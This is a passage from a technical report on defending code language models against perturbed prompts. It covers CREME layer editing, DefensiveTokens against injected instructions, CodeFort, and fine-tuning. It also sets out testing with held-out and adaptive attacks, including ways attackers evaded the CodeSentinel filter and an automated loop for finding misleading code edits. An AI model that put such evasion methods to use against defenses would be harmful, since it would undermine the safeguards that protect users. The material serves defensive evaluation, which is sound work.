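2. The perturbed prompt goes through the model again, but at one layer the hidden states from the original prompt replace its own. The later layers continue from there and produce new programs.
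3. The second step is repeated for every layer.

Write $A_{\text{orig}}$ and $A_{\text{pert}}$ for the two pass rates, and $A_\ell$ for the pass rate after the replacement at layer ℓ. The score of that layer is

$$\text{restoration}_\ell = \frac{A_\ell - A_{\text{pert}}}{A_{\text{orig}} - A_{\text{pert}}}$$

If the model solves the original problem 90% of the time and the perturbed one 20% of the time, a layer that raises the second rate to 76% recovers 56 of the 70 lost percentage points, for a score of 80%. CREME edits the layer with the highest score. If several layers tie, it picks the one whose hidden states differ most between the two prompts.

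The edit changes one matrix in that layer, the output projection of the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Gradient descent adjusts the matrix to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(h_{\text{pert}}, h_{\text{orig}}) + 0.1 \cdot \text{MSE}(h'_{\text{orig}}, h_{\text{orig}})$$

MSE is the squared distance between two sets of hidden states, averaged over the tokens. The target $h_{\text{orig}}$ is the original prompt's hidden states before the edit. The first term pulls the perturbed prompt's states, $h_{\text{pert}}$, towards that target. The second penalises the edit for moving the original prompt's states, $h'_{\text{orig}}$, away from $h_{\text{orig}}$. The procedure takes at most 20 steps and needs unit tests for the problem, but no correct program.

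Averaging over tokens could hide a large error at one important word. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in text summaries, where an altered prompt can produce a summary that looks the same overall but gets one name or conclusion wrong. Its training method splits the summaries into segments and penalises the ones whose meaning changes most. This seems at least as important for programs, since one wrong operator can make a program fail.

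### How much CREME recovered

Liu and colleagues tested CREME on CodeLlama 7B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, with HumanEval and MBPP prompts perturbed in 20 ways. For each kind of perturbation, they used one problem to edit the model, tested it on the others, and repeated this with each problem in turn.

They compared CREME in detail with other methods on two kinds of perturbation. The closest competitor was LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps a weight matrix *W* frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

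$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million values. With a rank of 16, *B* and *A* together contain only 131,072. Liu and colleagues trained the added matrices to bring the hidden states of the original and perturbed prompts closer together. These are the pass@1 scores, in percent:

| Model and benchmark | Perturbation | Original | Perturbed | With LoRA | With CREME |
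|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, HumanEval | Typos | 60.0 | 22.0 | 29.4 | 30.4 |
| CodeLlama, HumanEval | Missing prepositions | 58.3 | 15.0 | 28.3 | 28.7 |
| CodeLlama, MBPP | Typos | 68.8 | 20.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 |
| CodeLlama, MBPP | Missing prepositions | 71.0 | 19.0 | 32.7 | 33.1 |
| Qwen, HumanEval | Typos | 73.9 | 30.0 | 37.9 | 42.2 |
| Qwen, HumanEval | Missing prepositions | 62.5 | 23.8 | 19.8 | 35.4 |
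| Qwen, MBPP | Typos | 78.0 | 19.0 | 42.7 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, MBPP | Missing prepositions | 76.9 | 37.5 | 47.7 | 54.8 |

On average, CREME raised the score from 23.4% to 37.3%, against 68.7% on the original prompts. Liu and colleagues describe this as a 63% improvement, which is relative to the low starting score. The gain recovers about 30% of the score lost to the perturbations. On CodeLlama, CREME performed almost the same as LoRA. Having the model clean up its own prompt lowered the score in six of the eight settings.

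Across all 20 kinds of perturbation, CREME recovered an average of 30% of the loss. It did worst on rephrased sentences, recovering 16%. It did better on MBPP than on HumanEval, perhaps because MBPP prompts are shorter and more alike.

These gains would be much smaller on a typical set of prompts, because Liu and colleagues kept only prompts whose pass rate had fallen by at least 30 percentage points. In earlier work they cite, such perturbations lowered code models' performance by only about 5% or 6% on average. Recovering 30% of that loss would improve the overall score by less than 2%.

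The filter can also create an apparent gain by chance. Suppose a model solves each version of a problem half the time on average, but in one run it solves the original in seven of ten attempts and the perturbed version in four. The filter keeps this problem, and a second run on the perturbed version would probably score higher without any edit. Liu and colleagues don't say whether their baseline comes from a new run. Two other editing methods gained much less on the same prompts, so chance is unlikely to explain all of CREME's gain.

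CREME did little harm on clean prompts. Liu and colleagues made 40 edits for each combination of model and benchmark, then ran the edited models on the full original benchmark. Pass@1 changed by between −0.22 and +0.68 points. These are probably averages over the 40 edits, so an individual edit could have done more damage, and a developer should test the edited model before using it.

The biggest gap in the evidence is whether an edit protects against other kinds of perturbation. Liu and colleagues tested each edit only on the kind that produced it, so an edit made for typos might do nothing for paraphrases. They also didn't test whether several edits work together in one model, which a developer would need if users introduce many kinds of perturbation.

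### Does the damage sit in particular layers?

Liu and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to perturbation is concentrated in the middle and deep layers. Layers 28 and 30 accounted for over 40% of CodeLlama's edits, and the edits to Qwen clustered around layer 17.

The method for choosing the layer may have produced this pattern. Once the original prompt's hidden states replace the perturbed ones, every later layer works from the original prompt. Replacing them in one of the first layers therefore removes almost all of the perturbation's effect, so early layers should score well wherever the damage occurs. With only a few attempts per layer, ties are likely. The tie-break then favours layers where the two prompts' states differ most, which are probably deeper in the model.

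Choosing which layer to edit seems to help, but most of the benefit was available without finding the right one. In one set of runs on the eight settings in the table, the full method recovered about 37% of the loss, and a version that edited a randomly chosen middle layer recovered about 30%.

A developer can also correct the model's hidden states as it runs, without changing its weights. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (2024) does this for models that predict the type of a variable, such as integer or string. The method starts with programs for which the model predicts the right type and makes harmless edits until the model gets the type wrong. At each layer, it subtracts the hidden state for the edited program from the state for the original and averages the differences over many pairs. Adding this average to the hidden state of a new program pushes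 the model back towards the right prediction. This needs no gradients, but the developer must be able to change the model's internal values. Writing a whole program would be a harder test than predicting one type.

### Trained vectors in front of the prompt

A language model converts each token into a vector called an embedding. In prompt tuning, a developer places a few extra embeddings in front of the input and trains only those. They work somewhat like a written instruction but don't have to correspond to words.

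Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, used five such embeddings to protect models against instructions hidden in a web page or document. If *t* stands for the five embeddings, *x* for the input and *y* for the desired response, training minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid [t; x])$$

by changing *t* while the weights θ stay fixed. They inserted malicious instructions into half of the 51,000 training inputs and left the rest unchanged. The undefended model wrote all the desired responses from clean inputs, so nobody had to label them.

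Training took an hour on four A100 graphics processors. That is about as much computation as fine-tuning the model would take, because the gradients must still pass through every layer to reach the embeddings. The saving comes after training, because one copy of the model can serve requests with or without the extra embeddings.

On TaskTracker, a benchmark of over 31,000 inserted instructions, the defense reduced the share that models followed from 27.0% to 0.24%, averaged over four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The most effective written warning reduced it only to about 11%. The defense barely changed the quality of ordinary responses. It was much weaker against attackers who knew the five embeddings and optimised their text to defeat them. On a different set of inputs, those attacks succeeded 95.2% of the time without the defense and 48.8% with it.

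The trained embeddings are over 100 times as large as those of ordinary tokens, measured by the sum of their absolute values. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that no combination of ordinary words could have the same effect. Llama 3.1 8B's answers beat a reference model's 28.5% of the time with five trained embeddings at the beginning of the prompt, but only 5.1% of the time with them at the end.

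Chen and colleagues designed this defense for inserted instructions only, so their results provide little evidence about reworded questions or renamed variables. A developer could train embeddings on perturbed prompts in the same way, using the model's answers to the original prompts as targets. DefensiveTokens can be left out when the data come from a trusted source, but these new embeddings would always have to be included, because any honest user might send a perturbed question.

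Trained vectors can be fragile. SVEN uses a trained prefix to make a code model write secure programs, but *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) found that adversarial prompts made the model's programs less secure.

### Training on perturbed source code

Fuller training needs more data but can cover many kinds of perturbation at once. In *CodeFort*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three sizes of CodeGen, an open code model, on files from a large collection of open-source code. They perturbed about a quarter of the files and kept the originals as well.

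A code model learns by predicting each token in a file from the tokens before it, so training on damaged code could teach it to write typos and dead code. CodeFort avoids this by leaving the inserted errors out of the training loss, so the model reads them but doesn't learn to produce them. But CodeFort keeps renamed variables in the loss, because a model that sees a loop over `b` should go on using `b`. It also penalises the model when its predictions for the unchanged parts of the file differ between the original and the altered copy.

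The table shows results for the largest model, which has 6 billion parameters. The perturbation columns use the strict score, which requires the model to succeed on all ten altered versions of a problem. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Clean problems | Descriptions | Function names | Code syntax | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.3 | 12.8 | 14.4 | 2.2 | 25.5 |
| Original files only | 47.3 | 20.2 | 22.2 | 2.6 | 35.8 |
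| Some files replaced by altered copies | 45.3 | 20.5 | 21.9 | 27.7 | 42.2 |
| Full CodeFort method | 45.5 | 23.1 | 22.5 | 27.7 | 44.9 |

For altered descriptions and function names, further training on ordinary code gave most of the benefit, perhaps because the model became better and more consistent at programming. Ordinary training hardly helped with altered syntax, which includes renamed variables and dead code, but training on altered copies raised the score from 2.6% to 27.7%. On clean problems, the model scored 1.7 points lower with the full method than with ordinary training, but still slightly higher than before the further training.

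### Training on perturbed instructions

*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* examines the same question for written descriptions. The researchers took 30,087 programming instructions paired with answers, altered characters, words or whole sentences in the instructions, and fine-tuned five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. CodeLlama 7B appears twice because they trained it at two levels of numerical precision. They used LoRA for the larger models and updated every weight in the smaller ones.

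These are the average HumanEval results. The relative loss is calculated for each model using the same formula as Hossen and Hei's CDRA, then averaged.

| Training | Clean pass@1 (%) | Perturbed pass@1 (%) | Relative loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 6.2 | 78.2 |
| Original instructions | 30.9 | 26.3 | 12.8 |
| Perturbed instructions | 29.9 | 26.8 | 8.2 |

Nearly all the improvement came from training on clean instructions. Perturbing the instructions raised the score on perturbed problems by half a percentage point, which is less than one of the 161 problems, and lowered the score on clean ones by one point. Similarly, ordinary demonstrations in Codex's prompt produced most of the improvement that perturbed ones did.

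The relative loss overstates how much the perturbed instructions helped. The gap between clean and perturbed scores narrowed from 4.6 to 3.1 points, but two-thirds of the narrowing came from the lower clean score. CodeLlama at full precision gained 3.9 points on perturbed problems, while DeepSeek-Coder lost 2.8.

The untrained models' loss of 78% is suspiciously large for changes such as typos and synonyms. These models had not been trained to follow instructions, so part of the loss may come from how the altered prompts were presented. If so, training on any set of clean instructions would fix that part, which would help explain why the original instructions worked so well.

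Training on one kind of perturbation could make a model worse at handling others, as these pass@1 scores for StarCoder 1B show:

| Training | Clean (%) | Character changes (%) | Word changes (%) | Sentence changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Original instructions | 21.3 | 14.3 | 18.4 | 18.9 |
| Character changes | 17.9 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Word changes | 17.1 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 16.8 |
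| Sentence changes | 20.7 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 20.0 |
| All three kinds | 20.2 | 16.6 | 18.5 | 19.2 |

Training on character changes helped slightly against character changes, but left the model worse at handling word and sentence changes than training on clean instructions did. Training on word changes cut the relative loss from word changes from 13.6% to 3.5%, but the model's clean score fell so much that it solved fewer of the altered problems. Training on a mixture of all three kinds was the safest choice. Most of these differences amount to only a few problems, so the pattern needs confirmation on a larger benchmark.

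The best results came from perturbing 50% to 70% of the instructions. Doubling the number of instructions to about 60,000 reduced the relative loss further for four of the six model versions, but tripling it mostly didn't help further. With a quarter or half of the original data, clean accuracy fell by 15% to 25% and the relative loss rose by 20% to 40%, so even 15,000 instructions were too few for this method to work well. The researchers altered only the descriptions, so these results can't show whether such training helps against misleading variable names.

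### Choosing between the methods

The scores of these methods aren't comparable, because the tests used different models, perturbations and ways of selecting prompts. What the methods require is easier to compare:

| Method | Data used | Training | Access needed | Tested against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREME | One problem in two versions, with unit tests | Up to 20 steps on one matrix, after trying every layer | Weights and hidden states | The same kind of perturbation in other prompts |
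| DefensiveTokens | About 51,000 instructions, answered by the model | One hour on four A100s | Gradients for training, then the ability to insert embeddings | Inserted instructions |
| CodeFort | A large collection of source code | Fine-tuning on original and altered files | Weights | Changes to descriptions, names, syntax and layout |
| Perturbed instructions | About 30,000 to 60,000 pairs | Usually two passes through the data, with LoRA or all weights | Weights | Character, word and sentence changes in descriptions |

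CREME is the only one of these that suits a team with a handful of examples. It makes most sense for a fault the team can already name, such as failing when users leave out prepositions. The team can make the edit from one such failure, then test it on others and on some prompts with different errors.

A team with tens of thousands of examples should first fine-tune the model on clean examples, since this improved both clean and perturbed scores in most cases. It can then train a second copy of the model on a mixture of clean and perturbed examples and compare the two. If the model has to read existing code, the perturbed examples should include renamed variables and dead code, because CodeFort's gains over ordinary training were largest on those changes.

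Customers of a closed model can try the same comparison if the provider offers fine-tuning, because they can perturb the examples before uploading them. They can't use CREME, and they can use trained embeddings only if the provider trains and releases them.

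## Checking the defense against new attacks, clean inputs and cost

Most of the gains reported for prompt-based defenses come from tests that favour the defense. These tests use altered inputs that were fixed in advance, and Zhang and colleagues also assume that the defender knows what attacks to expect. A defense that does well in these tests may still fail on an untested kind of perturbation, and it may make the model perform worse on ordinary inputs.

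### Withholding one kind of perturbation

A developer can build the defense without one family of perturbation, then test it on that family. For example, if the families are renamed variables, dead code, print statements and false comments, the developer uses three of them to write the cleaning instruction or pick the perturbed demonstrations, and tests the result on the fourth. The developer repeats this for each family and compares the four scores with those of a defense built from all four. If the scores on the omitted families are much lower, the defense works mainly against perturbations the developer anticipated.

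One more attack family is also worth holding back until the final test. If a developer sees a poor score on false comments and then adds comments to the cleaning instruction, false comments no longer count as an unseen attack.

GPT-4 wrote both cleaning instructions for Zhang and colleagues after seeing examples of the attack used to test them, so neither has been shown to work against a new attack.

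Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) did withhold attacks in *CodeSentinel*. Their filter scans code from outside sources for text planted to mislead a code model, and removes or neutralises it before the model reads the code. It runs three checks, in order of how much computation they need. The first looks for suspicious wording and structure, and the second looks for text that a small language model finds improbable. The third replaces one piece of code at a time and measures how much the small model's prediction changes.

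Cheng and colleagues set a threshold for each check using examples from six attack families. They then left out one family at a time, reset the thresholds and tested the filter on the omitted family. The average F1 score fell from 0.80 to 0.76. Two of the families rename or rewrite code without changing its behaviour, which makes them the closest to the perturbations in this report. Their scores fell further, from 0.80 to 0.67 and from 0.77 to 0.63.

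This is still a mild test, because only the thresholds changed. Cheng and colleagues had designed the checks with all six attack families in mind, so an attack they had not anticipated could do more damage.

### An attacker who knows the defense

Anyone who expects deliberate attacks should also run an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the defense. Cheng and colleagues tried three against the most expensive of their checks:

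| What the attacker does | Why it might work | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | – | 0.82 |
| Adds 20 harmless but surprising pieces of code | The filter examines only a limited number of pieces | 0.74 |
| Rewrites the surrounding code so that the planted text looks less surprising | The filter examines only surprising pieces | 0.66 |
| Plants several copies of the same text | Removing one copy leaves the others in place | 0.62 |

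Cheng and colleagues call these scores AUROC in their table and F1 in their text. AUROC is more likely, since they report an AUROC of 0.82 elsewhere. If the scores are AUROC, guessing would score 0.5, so planting copies removed over 60% of the filter's advantage over guessing. Their conclusion that the filter "does not collapse" seems generous.

Attackers can get around the defenses in earlier sections in similar ways. For example, a cleaning tool can miss disguised dead code, and a false comment can survive in every renamed copy of the program. If the defense is a warning to trust the docstring, the attacker can put the false statement there.

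A developer can automate the search for such weaknesses:

1. Give a language model the defense and a clean function, and ask for ten edits that keep the function's behaviour.
2. Run the original and edited functions on the same inputs, and discard any edit that changes a result.
3. Send the remaining versions to the defended code model several times each, and record how often it errs.
4. Return the most damaging edits to the language model as starting points, and repeat until a fixed number of queries has run out.

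The undefended model should face the same attack with the same number of queries. A stronger attack will raise the attack success rate (ASR) with or without the defense, so the difference between the two rates is the measure that matters. The results should also include the number of queries per function, because an ASR of 30% after 50 queries is much worse than 30% after 5,000.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 defenses against jailbreaks (prompts that extract harmful content) and inserted instructions. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) found that attacks on code models that look for security flaws succeeded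 more often when optimised on the target model than when transferred from another model. Neither paper tested the defenses in this report, but both give reason to distrust a low attack success rate (ASR) from a transferred attack.

### An audit of secure code generation

In January 2026, researchers at the University of Luxembourg published *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, an audit of three methods meant to make code models write safer programs. SVEN puts trained vectors in front of the prompt. SafeCoder fine-tunes the model on security examples. PromSec repeatedly repairs a program and rewrites its prompt until a static analyzer (a tool that inspects code without running it) finds no flaws or it reaches its limit on attempts.

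The researchers had GPT-4o alter the comments in the input. One alteration reversed security advice, changing "validate inputs" to "disable input validation". This is closer to an inserted instruction than to a perturbation, because it changes what the user asks for. Another alteration rephrased the comment as a beginner's question, which is an ordinary paraphrase.

With reversed advice, the share of programs rated secure by each method's own measure fell 13 points from 93.7% for SVEN and 8 points from 89.0% for SafeCoder. For PromSec, it rose from 88% to 95%.

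But those measures don't show whether the programs work. The researchers therefore ran all three methods on Python tasks with tests for both function and security. Two static analyzers and GPT-4o also judged each program, and a program was supposed to count as secure and working only if every judge and test agreed. These are the results, as percentages of the programs expected:

| Method | Prompt | Reported as secure and working | Passed the tests |
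|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | Ordinary | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| SVEN | Reversed advice | 9.3 | 1.3 |
| SVEN | Beginner's question | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| SafeCoder | Ordinary | 10.2 | 3.0 |
| SafeCoder | Reversed advice | 9.4 | 2.8 |
| SafeCoder | Beginner's question | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| PromSec | Ordinary | 15.5 | 13.3 |
| PromSec | Reversed advice | 17.6 | 3.1 |
| PromSec | Beginner's question | 15.2 | 4.8 |

The audit overstates how much the attacks reduced the share of programs that were both secure and working. It reports that the share collapsed to between 3.4% and 17.6% under attack, but the share was only 7.0% to 15.5% without attacks, and it rose under attack in two of the six comparisons.

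The reported shares also can't be right. A program that satisfies every judge must pass the tests, so the third column should never exceed the fourth, but it does in every row. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the third column nearly equals the share that GPT-4o rated secure, so the count probably left out the tests.

The test results alone are more useful because they set an upper limit on the true share of programs that were both secure and working. That limit was 3.0% to 13.3% on ordinary prompts and 1.3% to 4.8% under attack. It fell in all six comparisons, though only slightly for SafeCoder under reversed advice. The joint test leaves out the underlying models without a security method, so it can't show whether the methods helped.

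A developer who relied on a static analyzer would have missed most of these failures. When the comment was a beginner's question, the analyzer CodeQL rated 99.6% of PromSec's programs secure, but 76.0% of them didn't work. In one case, PromSec wrote a function that crashed because it called a method its input didn't have. The two analyzers and GPT-4o all rated it secure.

Missing answers can hide failures too. SafeCoder returned a program for only 45.7% of the tasks phrased as a beginner's question, and the researchers counted the missing programs as failures. Leaving them out would have raised SafeCoder's pass rate from 1.3% to 2.8%.

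### When does a defense pay for itself?

The break-even calculation for plain variable names works for any defense if its losses and gains are measured separately. Let *q* again be the share of inputs that are attacked, *L* the accuracy that the defense loses on clean inputs, and *G* the accuracy that it gains on attacked ones. The defense raises overall accuracy when

$$qG > (1-q)L, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

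With perturbed demonstrations in the prompt, GPT-4 kept 91.94% of the clean function names it had previously got right, so *L* is 8.06 points. Its ASR fell from 21.04% to 14.63%, so *G* is 6.41 points. The threshold is

$$q > \frac{8.06}{8.06 + 6.41} \approx 56\%$$

With the perturbation-aware cleaning instruction, GPT-4 kept 94.96% of its clean answers and its ASR fell to 3.86%:

$$q > \frac{5.04}{5.04 + 17.18} \approx 23\%$$

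These figures overstate the loss, because Zhang and colleagues measured it only on the 670 functions, out of 1,000, that GPT-4 had named correctly without the defense. A defense can't improve the results on those functions, and the measurement leaves out any of the other 330 that GPT-4 names correctly only with the defense. If the overall loss were as large as these figures, it would rule out perturbed demonstrations almost everywhere, since few systems receive attacks in more than half of their inputs.

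With perturbed demonstrations, GPT-4 stopped naming 54 clean functions correctly and named 43 more attacked ones correctly. If it also newly named 30 of the other 330 clean functions correctly, the net loss on clean functions would be 24, and the threshold would fall to 24/(24 + 43), or 36%. If it newly named 54 correctly, the net loss would be zero. Chance variation between runs alone would probably cause some changes in both directions.

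Another result suggests that the net loss may be small. When Zhang and colleagues added the "I don't know" option, which GPT-4 never used, accuracy on all 1,000 clean functions fell from 67.0% to 64.5%. Because the prompt was different, this figure can't replace the missing one for perturbed demonstrations.

The calculation also omits gains on the attacked versions of those 330 functions, so anyone repeating it should measure *L* and *G* on all inputs, including those the model originally got wrong.

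The threshold also assumes that all errors cost the same. If an error on an attacked input does *w* times as much damage as an error on a clean one, the condition becomes

$$q > \frac{L}{L + wG}$$

With *w* = 10, the 56% threshold falls to 11%. Such a *w* could apply to a system that screens for malicious programs, where letting one through is much worse than delaying a harmless one.

### Harm that the main score can miss

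A defense that helps under attack can do harm on ordinary prompts. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* found this with retrieval for JavaScript. When prompts named a package that didn't exist, adding entries from the package registry lowered the average share of invented names by 18.4 points. On ordinary prompts, it raised the share for seven of the eight models, by 12.7 points on average over all eight. By the formula above, retrieval would reduce invented names overall only if more than about 41% of prompts named a nonexistent package. This estimate is rough because it assumes every prompt yields the same number of package names.

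Sometimes the damage from a defense appears in a different measure. Some of the defenses that change how a model picks tokens also made it write invalid code. With one of them, 29% of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's Rust programs contained syntax errors. Another reduced the number of valid packages in the programs as well as invented ones, so part of its apparent success came from using fewer packages.

The study scores what share of the recommended packages are relevant to the task and what share of the relevant packages the model finds. A model that recommends nothing gets zero, even though it invents no names. Always choosing the most likely token gave the best average balance between avoiding invented names and remaining useful.

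With Cheng and colleagues' filter, clean programs still compiled, but pass@1 on MBPP fell by 6.2 points. On a test of code completion in larger projects, the share of exact matches with the original code fell by 32.7 points. Exact match counts even a harmless name change as a failure, and a looser measure of similarity fell by only 6 points, so the drop in pass@1 is stronger evidence that the filter harms performance on clean inputs.

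### Repeat runs and fair controls

In *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025), four models looked for the faulty lines in Java programs, 13 times each at a temperature of 0. Their answers varied between runs for 42% to 87% of the programs, depending on the model and dataset.

A model can give different answers across runs and still get the same score. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 different programs per experiment at the same setting, and all of them were correct. GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature, but in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) its success rate with a few-shot prompt stayed close to 96% over three runs. Scores can vary more on harder tasks. *M-GATE* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy changed by a few points between repeated runs, with the largest changes in reasoning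 models.

Three runs per condition is a sensible minimum. In the package study, 30.0% of the JavaScript packages that DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B named on ordinary prompts did not exist, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points over three runs. With that much variation, a single run could easily make a useless defense look five points better than no defense.

Fixing the random seed doesn't solve this problem. The secure code audit ran SVEN and SafeCoder once because their released versions give identical output every time. Those results are reproducible, but another seed might have produced different ones.

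Because the defended and undefended models are tested on the same inputs, a developer can count the inputs that only one of them gets right. Let *b* be the number that only the defended model gets right, and *c* the number that only the undefended model gets right. If the defense has no effect, *b* and *c* will typically differ by about √(*b* + *c*), and a difference more than twice that is reasonable evidence of a real effect.

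Suppose a defense corrects nine answers and spoils four on 182 questions. If it were equally likely to correct or spoil an answer, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √13, or about 3.6. The actual difference is 5, so it could easily be chance. At the same rates on 1,000 questions, the defense would correct about 49 answers and spoil 22. That difference of 27 is more than three times the standard deviation of √71, or about 8.4, so it would be unlikely to be chance.

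Each defense also needs a control that matches its prompt length and amount of computation. Otherwise, the benefit of a longer prompt or more computation could be mistaken for robustness. Perturbed demonstrations should be compared with an equal number of ordinary ones, and a warning with a neutral instruction of the same length. If a defense votes over five altered copies of the input, the control should vote over five answers to the original input.

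Tuning can also make a defense look better than it is. The package study used one fixed configuration of each defense for all eight models and four languages. This may understate what some defenses could achieve, but it makes it less likely that a defense did well only because many settings were tried. A developer who revises a defensive prompt ten times should put similar effort into the ordinary prompt, then compare the two on inputs not used for the revisions.

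### A worked budget

The cost of a defense depends mostly on how much text the model reads and writes. For example, suppose input tokens cost $1 per million, output tokens cost $5 per million, and a system answers 100,000 questions about code each month. Each prompt has 2,000 tokens, including 200 tokens of the user's code, and each answer has 100 tokens.

| Defense | Calls per question | Input tokens | Output tokens | Monthly cost |
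|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2,000 | 100 | $250 |
| A 60-token warning | 1 | 2,060 | 100 | $256 |
| Ten more demonstrations of 100 tokens | 1 | 3,000 | 100 | $350 |
| A separate call to clean the code | 2 | 2,300 | 300 | $380 |
| 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 1 | 2,000 | 1,100 | $750 |
| A vote over five renamed copies | 5 | 10,000 | 500 | $1,250 |

The cleaning call reads the user's code and a 100-token instruction, and writes the code out again. It adds half as many tokens as the ten demonstrations but costs more, because output tokens are more expensive. It also makes the user wait for two calls in a row, whereas the five calls for the vote can run at the same time. The extra demonstrations would be cheaper with a provider that charges less for repeated prompts, as long as they stay the same for every question.

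Whether these costs are worthwhile depends on how many correct answers the defense gains. Suppose that 10% of the questions contain misleading code, and that the cleaning call corrects the answers to 15% of those questions but spoils the answers to 0.5% of the clean ones. Each month it gains 1,500 correct answers and loses 450. The net gain of 1,050 costs an extra $130, or about 12 cents per additional correct answer.

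If only 2% of the questions are misleading, the defense gains 300 correct answers but loses 490, a net loss of 190, and it costs the developer $130 a month.

The test is cheap by comparison. It could use 500 inputs, each in one clean and four perturbed versions, with three prompts: the ordinary prompt, one with ten perturbed demonstrations added, and one with ten ordinary demonstrations added as a control. Running every combination three times takes 22,500 calls and costs about $71 at these prices. An adaptive attack with 50 queries on each of 100 inputs adds about $18, plus the cost of the model that proposes the edits. Writing the correct answers and checking that the perturbations are harmless will probably cost more than the calls.

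### Order of work

1. Collect inputs from real use, including ones the model gets wrong, and make perturbed versions. Set aside one family of perturbation and some clean inputs for the final test.
2. Run the undefended model three times on the rest. If perturbation hardly lowers its accuracy and deliberate attacks are not a concern, stop here.
3. Add the checks that don't depend on the model's judgement, such as running existing tests or looking up package names. Delete comments or dead code only where the task doesn't need them.
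4. Improve the ordinary demonstrations, then try step-by-step reasoning and a short warning.
5. If that isn't enough, try perturbed demonstrations or a cleaning instruction, and then voting. Consider editing or fine-tuning the model only if the weights or a fine-tuning service are available.
6. Compare each change with a control of equal length and equal number of calls. Drop it if the gain could be chance.
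7. Calculate the break-even share from all inputs, and compare it with an estimate of how many real inputs are misleading. Work out the monthly cost at the same time.
8. Test the chosen defense once on the inputs set aside in step 1. If users may be hostile, run an adaptive attack as well.
9. Repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model, since a new version may need a different defense or none.
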